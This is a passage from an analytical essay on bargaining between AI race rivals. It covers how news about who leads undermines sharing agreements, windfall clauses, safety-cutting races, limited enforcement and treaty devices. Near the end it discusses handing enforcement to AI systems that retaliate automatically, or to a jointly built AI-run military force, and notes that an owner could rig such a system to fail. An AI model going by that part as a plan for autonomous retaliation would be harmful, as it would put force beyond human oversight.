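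Differences in belief can even make a deal more attractive. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a forum post that introduced Forethought's paper, OscarD suggested that the United States and China might jointly build a superintelligent AI and let it work out what is right. If each side sincerely believes that its own values are correct, each will expect the AI to agree with it and will think it is getting a good deal, although at least one of them will be disappointed.

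News that brings beliefs together can make an agreement possible. Suppose each side is 95% sure of winning, which rules out any fixed division. A public test then convinces both that the United States has a 90% chance. China's estimate of its own chance drops from 95% to 10%, and there is now a surplus of 6,016 units. If both sides had started out giving each a 50% chance, the same test would have reduced the surplus from 9,800 units to 6,016. Whether the test helps or harms depends on how overconfident the two sides were beforehand.

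Public statements by Chinese developers don't suggest that they are overconfident. Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* reports that at a Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, said that the gap with the US might be widening. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, was more hopeful. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, he thought that China could realistically catch up in three to five years. World Journal's *中美AI競賽誰勝出？* ("Who will win the US–China AI race?") reports that he thought China would probably lead the world if it could overcome its shortage of computing power and develop a more mature market.

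These are forecasts about companies' technology, not estimates of *p*, but they give a sense of how much the two countries could disagree before a fixed division fails in the model. If China thought its chance was 20%, it would demand about 6 units. If it were about as optimistic as Yao and thought its chance was 60%, it would demand about 251, and a fixed division would fail only if the United States were more than 99.7% sure of winning. The speakers may also have had reasons to sound pessimistic. They blamed the gap partly on limited computing power, and companies that want more government support gain little by claiming they are about to win.

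A more common problem might be that optimistic parties choose to wait. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reviews models of negotiators who overestimate their bargaining position. Optimism alone can't explain long delays. But optimists who expect to learn during the negotiation will hold out, because each expects the evidence to persuade the other side to accept worse terms. In an earlier model, from *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz), the parties settle immediately if they learn slowly enough. At any speed of learning, though, the delay can be arbitrarily long if they are patient enough.

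This can happen in Forethought's model too. Suppose a test next year will make one side a 90% favourite, and the two sides will then split the surplus equally. Each believes it has a 70% chance of being the favourite, so each values waiting at about 5,430 units. No division of 10,000 units today can give both that much, so they wait. But if the test is equally likely to favour either side, waiting is worth only 4,590 units to each, less than the 5,000 each would get from an even split today. AI rivals are likely to be in this position because they can expect new evidence every few months.

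Yildiz also finds that optimists who face a deadline tend to agree just before it. A race for advanced AI has no known deadline, so two sides that plan to sign at the last moment might easily find that one of them has already won.

### When an agreement changes the race

Forethought assumes that *p* and the 10,000 units are the same whether or not the two sides sign. But an agreement will affect how hard each side tries to win, how safely it does so, and how much there is to divide.

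In the model, the difference in utility between winning and losing is 4. If the winner has to pay the loser 1% of the total, the winner has 9,900 units and the loser 101, and the difference falls to about 2, which halves the incentive to race. The payment also raises the certainty equivalent of the race at even odds from 100 units to about 1,000. A payment of 25% raises the certainty equivalent to about 4,330 and cuts the difference in utility to less than 0.5. Small payments have such large effects only because the model assumes logarithmic utility and leaves the loser with a single unit if there is no payment, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken literally.

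Sharing could shrink the total, because each side might leave the expensive research to the other if it knows it will receive part of whatever the other develops. OscarD also worries that sharing the future between two powers would leave them open to wars, threats and wasteful competition for resources in space. At even odds, the two sides need only 200 units between them to be better off than if they raced, so they would still gain from signing if sharing destroyed 90% of the total. If one side has a 99% chance of winning, they need 9,121 units, and a loss of 9% is enough to make the deal pointless. An agreement signed early, while the odds are still close to even, can therefore waste much more than a late one and still be worthwhile.

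The effect on safety could work in the opposite direction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which hasn't been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes this risk but gives a rival that keeps racing a better chance of winning. Whether each state pauses depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one side is, how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how much more the winner gets than the loser.

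When the two states are nearly level and neither fears a catastrophe enough, both race, even if they know it will probably end badly. If the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of fear. A sharing agreement reduces that advantage directly, so it could make a pause easier to reach. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about the technology helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A race is therefore most tempting when the odds are even, which is also when the surplus from sharing is largest.

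The risk of a catastrophe also changes how much harm news does. Suppose that the race in Forethought's model has a 15% chance of leaving both sides with 1 unit, and that an agreement would remove this danger. As in the late merger between A and B, removing the danger gives both sides more to gain from signing:

| Favourite's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Surplus with no risk of catastrophe | Surplus with a 15% risk that an agreement removes |
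|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 8,850 |
| 99% | 879 | 7,676 |
| 100% | 0 | 7,487 |

Even a side that is certain to win, barring a catastrophe, would give up as much as three-quarters of the total to avoid the risk. Public news about who is ahead then barely reduces the surplus. The news still affects how the two sides divide the surplus, since the favourite can demand more than 2,500 units while the other side would settle for about 1. This result depends on both sides believing in the danger. A favourite that thinks its own precautions are good enough will act as if the middle column applied.

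News might also change the size of the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved a player forward faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long they had to catch up. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits earlier experiments on contests, in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize.

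A player's setback in this game hurt only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, and governments may not behave like people in an experiment. But if they do, announcing that one side is a 90% favourite could push the other side to take more risks. The favourite would then have a new reason to offer its rival a share of the gains.

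## When knowing each other's capabilities strengthens the case for sharing

A company that finds a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, and it might welcome an agreement that removed that reason. Building on an older model of a race between AI teams, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that companies therefore often have a stronger incentive to sign after they learn each other's capabilities than before, which is the opposite of what the Hirshleifer effect predicts. In Forethought's model, by contrast, news about who is ahead doesn't affect how carefully anyone builds.

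### How a narrow lead makes a race dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and some maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone.

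A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a rival's working AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity is how bad a rival's victory is, as a fraction of how bad a disaster is, so if *e* is 1, a team considers the two equally bad.

Suppose that A and B both know that A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's, and that enmity is 0.5. B can still win if it sets its safety more than 0.2 below A's. If A chooses safety *s*, undercutting A gives B an AI that works with a probability of just under *s* − 0.2, while letting A win is worth 0.5*s* to B. Undercutting therefore pays whenever *s* is above 0.4. To stay ahead, A keeps its safety down to 0.4, and the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it,

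winner's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to be completely safe. If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

If instead no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, this formula gives 2, which is above the maximum safety of 1, so both teams choose total safety.

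Armstrong and colleagues also consider a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take bigger risks than strong ones, because they need to. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
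| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Risk is usually highest when everyone's capabilities are public, but the last row shows an exception. If differences in capability are small and enmity is fairly low, a team that knows only its own weakness takes more risks than one that can also see how weak its rival is.

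This harm arises because some teams learn that a rival is close. It isn't the Hirshleifer effect, since no agreement is available. For each of the two teams in the first row, the average payoff falls from 0.75 if nobody ever learns the capabilities to 0.578 if everyone does.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a team may not know its own capability, because it knows what staff and money it has but not how hard AI will be to build or which route will work. That was reasonable in 2013, but it is harder to believe of companies that now have years of evidence about what they gain from extra computing power. The two right-hand columns are therefore probably closer to the present.

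### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In this model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace that assumption with a contest in which luck matters. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

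1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. The original model corresponds to an infinite *m*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. It is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capabilities as to know only their own. But public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, it's safer for both states to know each other's capabilities.

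When capabilities are published, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. This second effect fades quickly as *m* falls and luck matters more, because a state that is level with its rival then gains little by dropping a few more precautions. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly, so the danger persists at lower values of *m*.

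Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness tends to rise as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb, and the Manhattan Project hurried ahead in secret. If AI follows the same pattern, news about who is ahead will do the most harm late in the race.

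The historical evidence is more mixed than the model's results. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was a close second, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, pushed the American satellite programme forward. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Both cases fit the idea that publicity speeds up a close race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, which suggests that news of a wide gap can calm a race.

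The missile race of the 1950s is a harder case. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that better information might have prevented the American build-up. But most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that it had about 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had produced more than 1,000.

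### A windfall clause that starts only when everyone has signed

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives a share *τ* of the prize to good causes, and all the companies have the same donation enmity *d*, which measures how bad it is for them when the money goes to those causes, again as a fraction of how bad a disaster is. If *d* is 0.2, a donated prize is worth 0.8 to either company. With winner's safety *s*, the payoffs become

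winner: [(1 − *τ*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)] × *s*

loser: [(1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)] × *s*.

The clause leaves the winner with less money, but it makes the race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If the companies pledge the whole prize, the winner and the loser both get (1 − *d*) × *s*. Neither cares who wins, so neither has any reason to cut safety. A smaller pledge works like a reduction in enmity.

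A company might still refuse to sign because it would rather have its rivals make the promise. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, which economists call an assurance contract. No company can then end up sharing its winnings alone or benefit from its rivals' promises without signing, so each only has to decide whether it prefers a race in which everyone has signed to one in which nobody has. But the rule also gives every company a veto. If a company can withdraw after learning that it is ahead, its withdrawal ends the clause for everyone.

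The example that Bova and colleagues treat as typical has two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the companies learn each other's capabilities during the race, the winner's AI works 77% of the time, and each company's expected payoff is 0.578. If they sign before learning anything, pledge the whole prize and have a donation enmity of 0.2, each gets 0.8 for certain. They would gain from signing at any donation enmity below about 0.42.

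Safety accounts for 0.172 of that gain and sharing for only 0.05. If the companies were fully safe but had no clause, each would expect 0.75, because it would have an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5. Sharing helps only because the loser much prefers the donations to its rival's victory. If donation enmity were above 0.25, half the enmity between the companies, sharing would lower the average payoff, and the companies would sign only to make the race safer.

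*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result for companies that choose when to deploy a risky AI. If the company that deploys second receives half of the prize, nobody gains by deploying first, and each can wait until its system is safe. However, the shared half goes to the rival rather than to good causes.

The benefit of signing early is largest when the race is most dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the payoff without a clause drops to about 0.33, and companies would gain from pledging everything even at a donation enmity of 0.67, where they dislike the donations more than a rival's victory.

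### What the leader wants after learning that it leads

Bova and colleagues then compare this early clause with a late one, which the companies negotiate when they know each other's capabilities. They conclude that the companies are often more willing to sign late than early, so a company that signed early would rarely want to withdraw. The leader might ask to reduce its pledge but would still prefer the original clause to none.

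Their formulas give a different answer for their own example. The leader's payoff without a clause is simply the safety that its lead allows, since it wins for certain and its AI works with that probability. A pledge of the whole prize is always worth 0.8 to both companies. The table shows what else A could get at different leads over B:

| A's lead | Payoff to A and B with no clause | Pledge that A would like best | Payoff to A and B under that pledge |
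|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 83% | 0.83 and 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 65% | 0.87 and 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 24% | 0.95 and 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 and 0.45 | 12% | 0.98 and 0.54 |
| 0.5 or more | 1.00 and 0.50 | None | 1.00 and 0.50 |

When A's lead is 0.2, the claim holds. Without the clause, A would have to cut its safety to 0.4 to keep B behind it, so giving away everything in a safe race is twice as good for A. A would prefer to pledge only 65%, the smallest share that makes full safety stable. Bova and colleagues show that a leader that accepts a clause at all always prefers the weakest one that guarantees full safety.

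When A's lead is above 0.4, it is better off without the full pledge. The chance that the strongest of *n* companies leads by more than Δ is (1 − Δ/*μ*)ⁿ, so for two companies and a maximum capability of *μ* = 2, this happens in 0.8² = 64% of races. In 0.75² = 56% of races, A's lead reaches 0.5. A can then be completely safe without worrying about B, so any pledge would cost it money and bring no benefit. In the remaining 8% of races, A would reject the full pledge but accept a smaller one.

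So a leader would want to leave the early clause nearly two times out of three, in the example that Bova and colleagues call neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. They note that a leader who is already safe gains nothing from a clause. The problem is how they average over the possible leads. For each lead, they calculate the highest donation enmity at which companies would accept a late clause, which is 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. This is never below 0.5, the value it takes when *s* is 1. But at that point the largest pledge the leader will accept is zero, so the average includes 0.5 for a clause that gives nothing away.

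In this example, averaging their formula over all leads gives a late limit of about 0.59, above the early limit of 0.42, so late signing looks easier. But if the 56% of races in which the leader refuses every real pledge count as zero, the average falls to about 0.31 and late signing looks harder. Finding some clause the leader would sign is also different from keeping the leader in the clause it has already signed, which pledges everything.

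Their conclusion does hold in more dangerous races. The table keeps the donation enmity at 0.2, so that the full pledge is worth 0.8 to each company in every row:

| Companies | Maximum capability | Enmity | Each company's payoff with no clause | Races in which the leader prefers no clause to the full pledge | Races in which it refuses every pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 92% | 90% |
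| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 36% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 4% | 0% |

In the last row, where the companies hate losing and differ little in capability, almost every leader would stay in the clause. Several closely matched companies are therefore more likely to keep such a promise than two countries with a wide gap in capability.

### Sharing disappears, but safety mostly survives

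A leader refuses every clause only when it is already safe, so the refusals are less alarming than they look. Otherwise it wants at least a small pledge, and its favourite pledge makes the race fully safe. Companies that waited to learn each other's capabilities and then signed whatever the leader liked best would therefore have a safe race every time. But they would lose the donations, which is the Hirshleifer effect. In the 56% of races where the leader is far ahead, B would get 0.5 instead of the 0.8 that an early clause would have given it.

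On average, companies lose little by waiting until capabilities are known and then signing the leader's favourite clause. Before anyone knows the capabilities, waiting is worth about 0.762 to each company, compared with 0.8 for signing the full pledge early and 0.578 for never signing, so it keeps more than four-fifths of the gain. If the donation enmity is 0.3, waiting is better, at 0.737 for each company compared with 0.70 for the early pledge, because companies that wait donate only as much as safety requires. The two are equal at a donation enmity of 0.25.

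An early clause could capture much of this advantage by letting a company that is far ahead owe less. But this would reduce the pledge when rivals most need the insurance. It would also require everyone to agree on how far ahead the company was.

Bova and colleagues advise against waiting to sign until capabilities are known, because waiting is safe only if the companies can agree on terms very quickly. Persuading every competitor to sign might take a long time, and safety research might need to begin years before anyone knows who leads. In the model, the companies learn each other's capabilities, sign and choose their safety levels with no delay between these steps. In practice, they could cut corners on safety before they finish negotiating.

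The findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues weaken the case for a late clause in another way. If *m* is 2 for the same two companies, a lead of 0.5 gives a company only a 73% chance of winning when both are equally careful. Cutting safety then improves a company's chances so little that both choose total safety without any clause, whatever the lead. The only remaining gain from signing is the sharing. A leader values its position at *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of winning. This is more than 0.8 whenever *p* is above 60%, and the leader then refuses any pledge. A lead of about 0.2 is enough, and 81% of races have one that big. In less decisive races, then, news about rank does less harm to safety and more harm to the agreement.

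A long lead also looks less safe if the loser can cause a disaster. In the original model, only the winner's AI runs, so the loser's recklessness doesn't matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making the risk depend on both states' precautions, as it would if each ran dangerous tests during the race. Both then spend less on safety, because each bears only part of the harm its own cuts cause. The leader can't make such a race safe alone, so it has a reason to pay its rival to be careful even after it learns it will win.

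The rival's behaviour also depends on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In the model, a state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up, provided it isn't very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A big American lead over China might therefore make the race more dangerous, so the United States could gain by sharing.

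### News about rank and news about danger

Everything above concerns news about who is ahead, but a test can also reveal how dangerous the technology is, and that news affects everyone's prospects in the same direction. If two companies learn that safety precautions set them back more than they had thought, relative to the differences in their capabilities, they face a lower *μ*. When *μ* falls from 2 to 1, each company's gain from signing the full pledge early rises from 0.22 to 0.36, and the share of races in which a leader would refuse every pledge falls from 56% to 25%. Reassuring news has the opposite effect, and if *μ* turns out to be 10, a leader refuses every pledge in 90% of races.

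Learning about a shared danger can restore an agreement that was undermined when the rivals learned who was ahead. Similarly, in Forethought's model, the risk of catastrophe left a surplus to share even when one side was certain to win. The danger has to threaten the leader too. If a test shows that A's methods are unsafe and B's are safe, it has instead revealed that B is ahead.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to deploy an AI immediately or first test it privately for a period. The company that deploys first gets a larger share of the market. Because the companies built their technologies in similar ways, if one is unsafe, the other probably is too. When the chance that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, the companies deploy too early. As it rises, they begin to wait for each other, since each wants to learn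 from its rival's launch without taking the risk. When it is high enough, neither deploys, which is also what they would choose if they acted together.

If news of danger would make both companies stop anyway, they don't need an agreement. In the model with the windfall clause, this never happens, because a team nearly level with its rival will run almost any risk to win. An agreement would be most useful when the companies are worried but still won't stop on their own.

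*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but both companies staying level with safety research is a stable outcome. At intermediate risk both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. A signed agreement could settle those expectations.

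Suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies raced, and by 10% a year if both moved at the speed of safety research. Both would then prefer pacing if racing carried more than about a 10% yearly risk of disaster. Convincing evidence that raised everyone's estimate of that risk from 5% to 15% would shift both companies' preference from racing to pacing, whichever of them was ahead.

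The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see each other's capabilities, which helps them hold back. If one sprints, the other notices and responds, so sprinting gains little. When the companies can hide new capabilities for a while after developing them, restraint is harder to sustain, and a longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead in secret. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams choose once and can't react. Developers who train new systems every few months are probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's companies, at least until one of them thinks it can finish before anyone responds.

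Publishing research has a different effect from publishing the ranking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through the last stage before AI surpasses top human experts. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common limit on research. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings, they would slow to the same pace as under the limit, because nobody could get ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, evenly matched teams cut safety the most, because a team that does so keeps the lead it gains. Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, and the paper notes that real releases come late and incomplete and also reach foreign rivals. Laboratories that did publish everything immediately would have little need to insure each other.

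The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which players who fell behind took more risks, also varied how dangerous the game was. Players chose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk of a setback was high. Their separately measured general attitude to risk didn't significantly predict their choices once the researchers controlled for the players' positions and what had happened earlier in the game. Unsafe play could still continue under substantial risk because each player was responding to the other.

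A single test result can easily contain both kinds of news. If a company publishes evidence that its newest system can carry out serious cyberattacks without help, its rivals learn that the technology is dangerous and that the company is probably ahead. Everyone then has a reason to agree to share, but the company's probable lead also gives it a reason to refuse.

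## Whether a signed agreement survives the news

If A and B have already signed when they learn that A will win, the news does a different kind of harm. It gives A a reason to break an agreement that was worth making, because A gets 100 units by breaking its promise and only 62.5 by keeping it. Whether A pays depends on what B, a court or anyone else can do if A refuses.

If A wins and then breaks its agreement with B, the result looks like the Hirshleifer effect because the winner keeps everything in both cases, but the remedies differ. Delaying the news until both sides have signed prevents the Hirshleifer effect but doesn't stop the winner from breaking the agreement later. A court that can make A pay prevents the broken promise, but it can't make A sign once A knows it has won. B also has little reason to sign if it expects A to break its promise, and then there is no agreement for early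 news to prevent.

Economists call enforcement limited when a party can leave a signed agreement once it would lose too much by staying. Most treaties have limited enforcement because no authority stands above the states that sign them.

### Why payments shrink when one side's prospects improve

In a typical limited-enforcement model, the parties face the same risk repeatedly, and the only penalty for leaving is losing the insurance from then on. Suppose that every year either A or B, with equal chances, gets 100 units and the other gets 25, and they have agreed to split the total equally. With square-root utility, a party that wins this year gets a utility of about 7.91 now and in every later year if it stays, or 10 now and an average of 7.5 in every later year if it leaves.

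The choice depends on how patient it is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor *β* between 0 and 1, so that next year's payoff counts *β* times as much as this year's. On a scale where a constant payoff of 7.91 is worth 7.91, leaving is worth

(1 − *β*) × 10 + *β* × 7.5.

The winner stays in the agreement if *β* is above about 0.84. Less patient parties can still keep a smaller deal. If *β* is 0.8, the winner will hand over at most about 28 units instead of 37.5, and if *β* is 0.7, only about 6. If *β* is below two-thirds, it won't hand over anything.

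Now suppose that *β* is 0.9, so the equal split is safe, and everyone learns that this year's winner has a 90% chance of winning next year too. Leaving is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.09 × 9.5 + 0.81 × 7.5 = 7.93,

slightly more than staying. The other party can keep the winner in the agreement by accepting about 34 units this year. Payments therefore shrink just when one side's prospects improve.

Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, prove a general version of this. Countries need more patience for complete sharing when news about their future incomes is more accurate, whether the news is public or private. Less sharing survives if countries that leave can save some of their income for bad years, because leaving then hurts them less. Rewarding past payments helps sharing survive. In a large pool of countries with incomes like A's and B's, giving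 better terms later to those that pay now would reduce the patience needed for any sharing from two-thirds to one-half.

All of these agreements last because today's winner might need help tomorrow. If A's lead in AI is permanent, A gets 7.91 a year forever by staying and 10 a year forever by leaving, so it will leave however patient it is. The same is true if A can use its first win to make sure it never loses again.

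### When better public data help countries share risk

More accurate public news doesn't always weaken an agreement with limited enforcement. Denderski and Stoltenberg found an exception when countries also have private information about their own prospects.

In their model, many small countries insure each other against swings in national income. Each period, a country learns its current income and gets a public hint and a private hint about its next income. It then decides whether to stay in the agreement or leave for good. The terms can depend only on the public hint, because the model includes no way to make a country reveal the private one. To keep every rich country in the agreement, the others must therefore offer terms that satisfy the rich country with the best private news. Rich countries with worse private news get the same terms, although they would have stayed for less.

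More accurate public hints help to separate these countries. Suppose a rich country's private hint, which is right 90% of the time, points to another good year. A public hint that is right 70% of the time raises the country's chance of a good year to about 95% if it agrees and lowers it to about 79% if it disagrees. Good public news therefore makes the country only slightly more tempted to leave, while bad news makes it much less tempted. The agreement can then take much more from countries with a bad public outlook and only slightly less from the others, which leaves more for the poor countries.

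If private hints are worthless, the same public hint moves a country's chance of a good year from 50% to either 70% or 30%. A good outlook raises the temptation to break the agreement as much as a bad one lowers it. But satisfying a country with a good outlook takes more units of income than a country with a bad outlook gives up, because the first country already keeps more of its income and so values extra units less. Rich countries therefore keep more in total and poor ones get less, which is the Hirshleifer effect again.

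Better public data therefore help only if the private hints are accurate enough, rich countries are tempted to leave, and the agreement can achieve some sharing. In the example that Denderski and Stoltenberg plot, the harm and the benefit cancel out when private hints are right 70% of the time.

They then apply the model to real countries. In the Penn World Tables, a standard source of national income data, 18 of 39 industrial countries and none of 109 developing ones had the top grade for data quality. Developing countries also smooth out about 10% of the swings in their incomes, compared with 40% for industrial countries. In the model, making public data on developing countries as accurate as those countries' private information raises the share they smooth out from 10% to 29%, which is worth 0.88% of their yearly consumption. Industrial countries gain 0.10%, because they no longer need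 to transfer as much to the developing ones.

I'm not sure how reliable these numbers are. Nobody observes private information directly, so Denderski and Stoltenberg chose its accuracy to make the model match the low level of risk sharing. In this version of the model, governments of developing countries have to predict next year's income correctly 98% of the time. That seems implausibly high, and if poor countries share little risk for other reasons, better data would help them less than the model predicts.

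The mechanism might still matter for AI, since developers know much more about their unreleased systems than outsiders do. If several states had a working agreement and suspected each other of hiding a lead, published tests could show which of them weren't about to leave. But the model has many small countries whose luck keeps changing, and a test showing that one state is permanently ahead gives that state no reason to stay.

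### Holding a leader to its promise

Signing early protects an agreement from some news, even without a court to enforce it. In Forethought's model of a race for 10,000 units, suppose that the United States and China have signed an even split, and news then makes the United States a 90% favourite. Before signing, a favourite with those odds could have demanded well over half of the total. After signing, with logarithmic utility, it values going back to racing at only 3,981 units, less than the 5,000 it gets from the agreement, so a threat to leave isn't credible. It would leave only if its chance of winning rose above about 92%, or above about 70% with square-root utility. The agreement is hardest to protect when the leader is nearly certain to win and can ignore any court.

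Forethought first suggests stopping such a leader from emerging. The two powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. This works if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arms relied on satellites and inspections so that each side could observe the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, rivals would deter each other by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.

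Retaliation has to be severe to deter a power from breaking the agreement. Suppose one power holds 5,000 units under the agreement and can try to seize all 10,000. If failing would leave it with 1 unit, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 92%. If failing would leave it with 1,000 units, a 70% chance is enough, and if it could return to its 5,000 units after failing, any chance would be worth taking. These figures assume logarithmic utility, and a power with square-root utility would take bigger risks. They also assume that the victim can still retaliate, which a successful attempt would prevent.

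A shorter agreement gives a leader less reason to break it. For example, the powers could agree only on the resources they will use in the next 20 years, and negotiate again near the end. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But renewal brings back the Hirshleifer effect, as it does with yearly health insurance, because whichever side is the favourite by then can insist on better terms. Both powers would also have a reason to race as the expiry date approached.

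Another suggestion is for each power to hand some decisions to AI systems that would carry out the terms even if that power later objected. Such a system might retaliate automatically, and in proportion, if the other side violated the agreement. The Soviet "Dead Hand" was a cruder version, which could order a nuclear strike if the leadership had been killed. The system might also damage its own country if that country broke the agreement. A power that could take all 10,000 units would prefer its agreed 5,000 only if it expected to lose more than half of the 10,000 by breaking the agreement.

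The owner would have difficulty proving to the other side that the system will behave as claimed. An owner could design it to fail when it was needed, or replace it after developing something more capable. The powers would have to trust these systems early in the transition, before anyone had tested them in a crisis, and Forethought acknowledges that decision-makers might find them too strange.

The last suggestion is a jointly built enforcer, such as an impartial military force run by AI systems. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to be useful would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could resist tampering and be easy to inspect. The enforcer would still have to stay stronger than whichever state was ahead, so both states would have to give it their best technology, and each would be tempted to hold some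 back. Developing advanced AI jointly, as Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025, avoids this problem if neither state keeps a separate project. European Union members merged functions such as trade policy partly to make conflict unthinkable, although Britain could still leave.

Forethought is, on balance, hopeful that some mix of these devices could work. Proposals that stop anyone from getting far ahead seem more promising to me than those that punish a leader afterwards, because a decisive lead by definition lets the leader withstand punishment. But the preventive proposals also require the largest concession at signing, since both states would have to give up the chance to win outright.

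### Paying at signing

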